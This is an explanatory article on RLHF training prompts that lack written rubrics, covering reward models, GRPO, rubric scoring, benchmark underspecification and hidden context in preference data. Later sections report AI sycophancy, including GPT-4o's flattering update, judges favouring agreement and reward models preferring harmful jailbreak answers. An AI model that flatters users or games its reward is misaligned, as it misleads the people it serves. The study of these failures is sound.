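# Training examples without specifications: why many RLHF prompts lack rubrics, and what that does to learning

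## What does an RLHF training example contain, and what does it leave unsaid?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially useful as an assistant. During RLHF, developers give the model a prompt, people or another model score its answers, and an algorithm changes its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training,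 and the reward is its score.

A training example often contains very little. The whole example may be a prompt such as "I've had a headache for three weeks. What should I do?", with no model answer and no note on what a good answer would have to cover. The algorithm still requires a score for every rollout, so the score has to come from outside the example.

### Where the score comes from

In classic RLHF, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers rely on comparisons because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The labels are relative, so a poor response is still marked "chosen" if the other is worse. Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to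 eight points, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to "better" or "worse" before training.

People can't compare every rollout in a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and gives back a single number, r. The usual link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

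P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to the headache prompt would change none of them. A reward of 3.2 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

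A preference pair records which response was preferred but not why. Wolfe's overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists this as one drawback of preference data, because the criteria exist only in aggregate across many choices and developers lose fine control over them.

A language model can also score responses directly when developers prompt it to act as a judge. Wolfe lists the common arrangements, in which the judge compares two responses, rates one response on a scale, or rates it with a reference answer provided. A single overall rating without separate criteria is called a holistic score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that gave holistic scores as a baseline. The judge received only the prompt and the response and gave a mark from 1 to 10, which the experimenters rescaled to between 0 and 1.

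Some tasks need neither annotators nor a judge. If a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with it and return 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. This is called a verifiable reward. It is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it needs a task with an exact check, which a request for advice about a headache doesn't have.

### From scores to an update

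Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for turning scores into changes in the policy. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of its own group. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt. The comparison yields an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

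Suppose the policy writes four responses to the headache prompt, and they receive rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. The mean is 0.2, so the differences from the mean are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. Their squares add up to 1.0. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and the four advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. (Some implementations divide by one less than the size of the group. The standard deviation here would then be 0.58 and the largest advantage 1.2. A worked example in the course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fits that version: eight responses, half of them right, have a standard deviation of 0.53 and advantages of ±0.94.)

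The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy, usually the model from before this stage. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and rollouts. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used 64 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, so every update drew on 2,048 scored responses.

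If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, whether they are excellent or dreadful, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of that update. The advantage also applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, so the first sentence of a rollout gets the same push as the last, even if only the last was very good. The algorithm needs many rollouts to separate the text that earned the reward from the text around it.

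### Specifications and rubrics

A specification is any written statement of what counts as a good response, from one sentence to a long document. A rubric is a specification for one prompt, written as a list of criteria that a grader can check one at a time. The criteria usually have different weights, since leaving out an urgent warning is worse than leaving out a minor tip.

The rubric for the headache prompt below is invented for illustration and has no medical authority. Columns A to D show which criteria each of the four responses meets.

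| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for urgent care | +4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Advises an appointment with a doctor | +3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Asks how often the person takes painkillers | +2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | +1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Names one cause as if it were certain | −5 | no | no | no | yes |
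| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Advantage | | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The reward is a response's points minus its penalties, divided by the total positive weight, which is 10 here. Response A meets criteria worth 4, 3 and 2 points and gets 0.9. Response D loses 5 points for diagnosing a tension headache, meets none of the positive criteria and gets −0.5. *MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on the errors judges make when applying rubrics, gives an equivalent formula.

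Other papers score responses differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives undesirable properties negative weights, but keeps the final reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively, so that a response earns points for avoiding misinformation, and divide by the sum of all the weights. Under that convention, the last headache criterion would become "does not name one cause as if it were certain", worth 5 points out of 15, and a blank response would earn a third of the points. This makes no difference for GRPO. The four rewards become 0.93, 0.53, 0.40 and 0, but the advantages stay the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling applied to the whole group. With negative weights, rounding negative totals up to zero does change the advantages. The mean rises to 0.325,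 slightly above response B's reward, so training now pushes slightly against B, the response that advised seeing a doctor.

As an alternative to weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This spares developers from choosing exact weights but hides how the judge reached the score. A language model with access to a reference answer wrote the rubrics, which had between 7 and 20 criteria each. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that a verifiable reward is the smallest possible rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1 that a program checks.

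A longer list of criteria allows more distinct scores than a pass-or-fail check, which has only two. The five yes-or-no criteria in a column of the headache table can be filled in 32 ways, which produce 16 different scores. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that the intermediate scores matter most early in training, when nearly all responses are flawed and the algorithm needs to rank bad responses against slightly less bad ones. They add that if a judge makes independent errors of equal size on each criterion, the errors partly cancel in the total. For the four positive headache criteria, the variance of the total is then 0.3 times that of a single check. A mistake that the judge makes on every criterion, such as favoring confident prose, doesn't cancel.

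Even so, the optimiser receives only a number, such as 0.9 or −0.5, just as it would from a reward model, and not the filled-in column. The rubric's details help determine that number, but whether any of them reach the policy as text depends on where developers put the rubric.

### Where the standard sits

A prompt can include the standard that the response should meet. The person with the headache might have written: "I've had a headache for three weeks. Tell me which symptoms would mean going to hospital, and don't guess at the cause." This prompt contains two of the five criteria, and a policy that follows instructions reasonably well will meet both in most of its rollouts before training begins. Lambert gives a simpler example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. To build a preference pair, developers can generate one poem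 with the constraint in the prompt and one without, and label the first as chosen. The prompt used for training has to include the constraint. Developers can also add an entire rubric to a prompt that lacks one.

The standard can also be given only to the grader. The policy gets just the question about the headache, while the judge gets the question, the response and the table of criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues based their method on this difference. A language model used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents to write questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question, and a frozen judge marked its answer using the passage and the rubric. They liken the judge to an examiner with an answer key. Maths problems with stored answers and coding tasks with hidden tests also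 withhold the standard from the policy, and the tests may check for things the prompt never mentions.

Under this arrangement, the policy can learn about a criterion only through differences in reward. Suppose none of the four headache responses had asked about painkillers. The two-point criterion for asking would then have added zero to all four rewards and had no influence on which responses the update favoured.

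In the remaining case, no one has written the standard down. Suppose two annotators compare responses A and D. One picks A because it lists the warning signs. The other picks D, which is short and reassuring and sounds like a doctor. The dataset records their conflicting choices, and the reward model has to fit both as well as it can, along with many thousands of others. Whatever standard it learns is spread across its parameters, where no one can read it as a list. Similarly, a model judge that rates the response from 1 to 10 without a rubric relies on a standard for good headache advice that is stored in its parameters. A prompt with no written standard for either the policy or the grader is a specification-free example.

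A reference answer shows one good response without stating what makes it good, so it gives a judge more information than the prompt alone, but less than a rubric would. Annotators rarely work from instinct alone. Lambert describes the instructions that AI companies agree with their data vendors as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities. But those instructions cover a whole project. They don't list what the answer to a particular question about a headache should contain, and the training example doesn't include them.

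The same goes for the general documents in which some AI companies set out how their models should behave. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes such a document, or constitution, as a prior over criteria, which sets out the qualities that matter before any prompt arrives. A rubric is the result of conditioning that prior on a particular prompt. An organisation can therefore have a very long constitution and still train on the headache question with no rubric attached. An annotator who has absorbed a sound principle such as "Be careful with medical advice" must still decide on the spot whether leaving out the painkillers is a serious omission.

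Some evidence suggests that this last step matters. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with the same short list of generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than policies trained with a rubric for each prompt, which they attributed to generic criteria missing some requirements and common errors. But the experiment used one seven-billion-parameter model and a brief list, so it is weak evidence about what a long, carefully written constitution could do.

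## Why do so many training prompts come without a written standard?

Classic RLHF doesn't need a written standard for each prompt, since a reward model trained on annotators' choices is enough to produce a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria for a particular prompt in RLHF as usually implicit, either in people's comparisons or in a model's parameters. Many prompts also lack a written standard because they came from people who wanted help with something and had no reason to include grading criteria.

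### Prompts from user traffic

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three sets of prompts used to train it. The first had about 13,000 prompts, most written by hired labellers, who also wrote an example answer for each. For the second, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, as training data for the reward model. The third, used for reinforcement learning, had 31,144 prompts and no human labels.

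All 31,144 prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI told them it might train on what they typed. It removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. None of these steps added a description of what a good answer should contain.

OpenAI did have a written standard, a detailed set of instructions for its labellers. The published excerpt, from the version for the final evaluations, explains with examples what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told labellers to reward clear language, penalise rambling, and give credit for answering the question the customer meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. They also shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness,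 but a much more helpful response can win if it is only slightly worse on the other two and the subject isn't high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. In borderline cases, labellers should consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The training examples contained none of these instructions, which OpenAI revised during the project. It told labellers to put helpfulness first while it was collecting training labels, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. A stored ranking doesn't show which version of the instructions the labeller had read.

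Labellers did fill in something a little like a rubric, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether a response followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. But the questions were the same for every prompt, and the reward model's loss function used only the rankings.

### What users leave out

Half of the InstructGPT prompts for reinforcement learning had about 62 tokens or fewer, and a quarter had 19 or fewer. One example from Ouyang and colleagues is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Good advice would depend on whether the person is bored, exhausted or badly paid, which the prompt leaves out. OpenAI asked labellers to infer the user's intention as well as they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that because the labellers hadn't written the customers' prompts, they could misread what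 the customers wanted.

Labellers also tagged the prompts and found explicit non-safety constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, in 26.3% of those used to train the reward model. Roughly 74% had no such constraint, but that isn't the share without a specification. "What is the capital of California?" hardly needs a constraint, while a request for two paragraphs on reviving a career has one but doesn't indicate what the paragraphs should cover.

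The 26.3% is still the closest available figure to a count. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor the later accounts of training at DeepSeek and Qwen report what share of training prompts lacks a specification. The claim that many do is inferred from how developers collected and scored the prompts.

### Leaving the standard open on purpose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately omitted a written standard in its early work. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. They mostly let crowdworkers decide.

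A crowdworker typed a message, received two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training techniques worked, which they could do without defining helpfulness. They also expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people's intuitions are complex and easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For instance, someone can find a reply patronising without being able to write a rule that identifies every such reply. And they hoped that a large, varied dataset, together with the "wisdom of the crowd", would give about as much benefit for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked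 one.

This arrangement had an advantage over InstructGPT's because the person choosing between the responses had also written the message, so they knew what they were asking for even though they never wrote it down.

At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. The researchers had selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their dialogues, because they thought people who wrote well would also judge well, and they didn't filter anyone for agreement with others. They later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but they shared the same instructions, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their own 320 examples were a poor sample.

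Without a written standard, the 63% is hard to interpret. A researcher and a crowdworker may have disagreed because they wanted different things, or because one of them missed a factual error. If both had judged the responses against the same list of criteria, we could see which criteria they disagreed on.

Some of the missing criteria would also have been easy to write down. Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A program could check that every link leads to a real page, so the difficulty of formalising intuitions can't explain why that criterion was missing.

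### The cost of writing specifications

A preference comparison is useful well beyond the prompt it came from. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses so that OpenAI could train a reward model, which then scored responses to 31,144 unlabelled prompts. Scoring more prompts would have required only more compute. A rubric written for a question about headaches can't be used to score an answer about tax, so someone has to write a new one for the tax question.

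If an expert needed 20 minutes to write each rubric, rubrics for the 31,144 prompts would take about 10,400 hours, or a little over five years of full-time work. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a difficult medical question might take far longer. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing rubric methods generally assume a rubric is already available or easy to get, and concentrate on how to use it as a reward.

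Grading with a rubric also takes more work. In Bhattarai and colleagues' set-up, each update uses 2,048 responses with up to ten criteria each, so the judge may have to make 20,480 decisions, whereas a reward model would produce 2,048 scores.

Experts may also be unable to put everything they know into criteria. A doctor might recognise that an answer about headaches would frighten a patient unnecessarily, yet struggle to say how much alarm is too much. Bai and colleagues' remark about intuitions supports this explanation, but they offered it as a reason for choosing dialogue as their task and didn't test it. Weng and colleagues' design provides some indirect evidence. They wrote a rubric for every prompt and still added a separate overall score, because criteria judged one at a time can miss how the parts of a response work together. They report that removing components from their reward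 showed that the rubric and the overall score complement each other.

Tacit knowledge of this kind explains why a rubric may be incomplete, but not why a prompt has no rubric, since the same doctor could easily write "lists the warning signs that call for urgent care".

The cost argument has weakened since 2022. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubrics for 13,000 training prompts. It worked from the prompts alone, before training began, so they could reuse the same rubrics for every rollout. A model's rubrics may not be good enough, but developers no longer have to choose between paying experts for years and having no rubrics.

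### Coding tasks with unstated requirements

Even a programming task with exact tests can lack a full specification. If the hidden tests require something that isn't in the description, a policy that follows the description still fails.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, shows how this happens. Each task comes from an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests, which come from the change that the project's own programmers made. The person who reported the issue was writing to colleagues who could ask questions, and the programmer who fixed it wrote tests for that particular fix, so neither was writing with an exam in mind.

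OpenAI first tried to clean up SWE-bench in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* identified underspecified issue descriptions and tests that were often too specific. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500.

That wasn't enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

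| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | A task from the project pylint asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't contain. |
| Tests check for functions nobody requested | 18.8% | A task from the project sympy describes one bug in a mathematical function. The tests cover that bug and two other issues. |
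| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

In the pylint case, a programmer could solve the whole problem but name the function `read_type_hint` and fail before the tests checked what the code did. The equivalent for the headache question would be a judge who gave zero to every answer without the heading "Red flags".

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and flawed tasks are likely to be overrepresented among them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of a benchmark that had already been reviewed.

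OpenAI also found that a model could sometimes supply the missing requirement from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the website framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Django's release notes had evidently been in its training data, which gave it an advantage over an equally skilled model trained without them.

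OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

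The 30% covers several faults. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. Other prompts are misleading, and some tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported auditing the entire set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That range is closer to a measure of missing specifications, though it comes from one person's audit.

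The audits covered benchmark tasks and don't measure how often training tasks have the same faults. Developers who turn repositories into training tasks in the same way would probably reproduce some of these faults. With GRPO, a task like the pylint one could waste a whole group of rollouts, since they would all fail and get zero advantage. If one rollout guessed the name `get_annotation`, the update would reinforce the guess.

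### What laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from several sources of reward. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rules for tasks such as following a required format, and a model judge that compared responses with a reference answer. For other prompts, the developers trained a reward model on human preferences that gave each response a single score without a reference answer. They valued this method because it could handle a broader range of queries. A response to a question like the headache one, which has no stored correct answer, could still receive a reward.

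The Chinese company DeepSeek had already begun to rely on a model's own judgement, as described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, and the developers combined several of its judgements by voting. On RewardBench, a test of whether a judge can identify the better response, a majority vote of six raised the model's average score from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting makes the judgements more reliable, but developers can use it without writing down the standard behind them.

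*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models and prepared "rubric-guided" data for tasks that are hard to verify. A generative reward model, which can reason about a response in words before scoring it, evaluated the rollouts. DeepSeek used the policy itself as this reward model and trained it with reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer.

DeepSeek says that traditional RLHF needs extensive human annotation to train its reward model, while the new method needs only a small, diverse set of annotations. In 2022, collecting comparisons was cheaper than writing specifications, but for DeepSeek comparisons had become the expensive part.

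*DeepSeek-V4* is the clearest sign of a laboratory moving towards written standards for open-ended tasks, but the description doesn't specify whether "rubric-guided" means a separate rubric for each prompt or one for a whole category. DeepSeek also applied the method to specialist models, then trained the final model to match the output distributions of more than ten specialists. Any rubric therefore influenced the final model through what the specialists had learned.

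There is less evidence about other companies. Weng and colleagues cite three reports, including DeepSeek's and a 2026 report from the electronics company Xiaomi, as signs that rubric-guided, generative and program-based rewards matter in large-scale training. They don't say which of these rewards Xiaomi used for which prompts.

Researchers still train on user prompts with scalar reward models, perhaps partly because an existing reward model can produce measurable gains without anyone writing a rubric. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on prompts without verifiable answers from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model's score on the creative-writing part of the benchmark ArenaHard 2.0 rose from 33.3 to 57.9 with one scalar reward model and to 50.9 with another. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the gains were much smaller, from 22.4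 to 25.4 and 26.4 respectively. When Qwen3-8B itself acted as the judge during training, it reached 61.9 on creative writing and 32.7 on hard prompts. However, ArenaHard also relies on a model's preferences between whole responses, so it may reward the same qualities as the reward models.

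## What does a reward model learn when the standard is unstated?

When annotators disagree because they want different things from an answer, the reward model has no record of what each wanted. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context", defined as any information that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model.

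In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most customers get slightly better answers, while the few who need the grant may never hear of it. The hidden context here is the customer's income. In other cases, it could be a lapse of attention or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

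### How different standards become one ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning resolves such disagreements by a voting rule called the Borda count. The reward model scores one response above another exactly when the first has a higher average probability of being preferred to the alternatives.

Suppose annotators compare three new answers to the headache question. Answer A is a friendly two-sentence reply that recommends rest and water. B is a little longer and names the main warning signs. C covers every warning sign but takes two pages. Sixty percent of the annotators want something easy to read and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% care most about safety and rank them B, C, A, because A leaves out the warning signs and C makes them hard to find. The table shows each answer's chance of winning a comparison.

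| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. (Averaging instead of adding gives the same order.) B may well be the best answer, but nobody decided that safety should outweigh ease of reading. If we delete C, A comes first, so the order of A and B depends on whether the dataset includes an answer that every annotator considers worse than B.

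Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages puts B about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 points above C. The reward model would predict that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Its predictions for the other two pairs would each be off by 18 percentage points too. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the percentages are already exact and no set of three scores can reproduce them.

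The theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, unlimited data and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that training can give each response any score, but a neural network's shared parameters link the scores of different responses. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so the Borda count is an idealised description of it. Uneven sampling can change the ranking even in the small example. If the dataset had twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, A and B would tie, and if it had more than twice as many, A would come first.

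The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, the sums would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. To use invented numbers for the Pell Grant example, suppose that the 80% of customers who are well off each lose one point of benefit when the grant is mentioned, and the others each gain 20. The average customer gains 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

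### Telling the reward model which standard applies

The conflict in the headache example disappears if the reward model's input includes the standard. The model can then learn to rank A over B over C for "easy to read" and B over C over A for "safe". Both rankings fit the annotators' choices perfectly. Developers still have to decide which standard should count for someone with a three-week headache, but they can do so openly. If the standard is left out, the choice between them depends on who happened to annotate and which pairs they saw.

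Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real case using Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both kinds together, without labels to distinguish them. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

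| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost never preferred a harmful response, but it recognised helpful answers no better than chance. The combined model was a compromise that still preferred a quarter of the harmful responses. With two separate models, developers could choose how to combine the scores, for instance by rejecting any response that scores badly for harmlessness. But they would need a record of the standard behind each comparison, which often doesn't exist. The test measured only the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

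For data without such a record, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The loss for a comparison in which an annotator preferred response A to B is:

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula treats both scores as random draws and gives the probability that A's draw is higher. If annotators keep disagreeing about a certain kind of response, the model can fit their choices by giving those responses a larger σ. This spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it can remain however many comparisons developers collect.

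To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that context was missing, even though the method used no labels for the two objectives.

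Developers can also use the spread to make training more cautious, by rewarding a response for a score near the bottom of its range instead of its mean. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a refusal has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful response has the higher mean, but at the first percentile it scores −1.33 and the refusal scores 0.33. With this rule, the better of the two versions preferred harmful responses in 13.4% of jailbreak cases, roughly half the ordinary combined model's rate. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. Without the rule, both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did, in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, so the gain came from the cautious rule and not from modelling disagreement alone.

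A wide spread of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not who disagrees or why. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate range of scores for each step of a longer task can't show whether the same group loses out every time. They instead learn a set of reward functions meant to include a suitable one for each group, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They acknowledge that the problem doesn't arise when a model scores single responses, as in most language-model training.

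### Length, formatting and agreement

A reward model can also go wrong when annotators all apply the same standard. Suppose they all prefer headache answers that list the warning signs, and these answers are usually longer. A reward model that counts warning signs and one that counts words would then predict nearly the same choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) describes this as a known limit of learning from preferences: many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't identify the right one. A written criterion such as "lists the warning signs" would distinguish the two reward models, because a long answer without any warning signs would fail it.

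In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how far models rely on five features of a response: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. They made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of these features, and showed 100 pairs per feature to people, four reward models and three large language models acting as judges. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for vagueness and jargon.

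Some of the preferences had a visible source in the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models amplified some of these modest tendencies. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Lists were an exception, since people favored them about as much as the reward models did.

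People chose the flattering response about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate, but the language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with a judge that has no rubric could therefore increase flattery.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often five reward models switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that the user suggested. On multiple-choice maths problems that the models had initially judged correctly, the rate ranged from 25.2% to 86.9% across the models. Removing the internal direction associated with agreement lowered the rate in many cases, but for one model it raised the rate on maths problems from 75.6% to 88.7%.

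In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and reported that features such as length had weak effects individually, but their interactions influenced the reward model. A dataset can therefore look balanced on length and still train a reward model to favor long, supportive-sounding refusals.

Correcting the features one at a time is risky. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points from the reward for every token. The responses got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had neither harmful effect. The penalty was severe, at four or eight points per 100 tokens. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a four-point lead means a 98% chance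 of being preferred. A gentler penalty might do less damage. Still, brevity was only one of the missing criteria, and enforcing it left the policy free to raise its reward by sounding certain.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

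OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

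A thumbs-up is an extreme case of an unstated standard, because it could mean that an answer was correct or just pleasant to read. But OpenAI did have a written standard for how its models should behave, the public Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The results of those tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

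The episode shows that a general document offers little protection if neither the reward nor the release tests enforce it, though it doesn't show that a rubric for each prompt would have prevented the problem. OpenAI had also acknowledged a version of the hidden-context problem a few days earlier in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it noted that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

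### Finding what a dataset rewards

Developers can try to find out what a preference dataset rewards before they train on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and looked for concepts that were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

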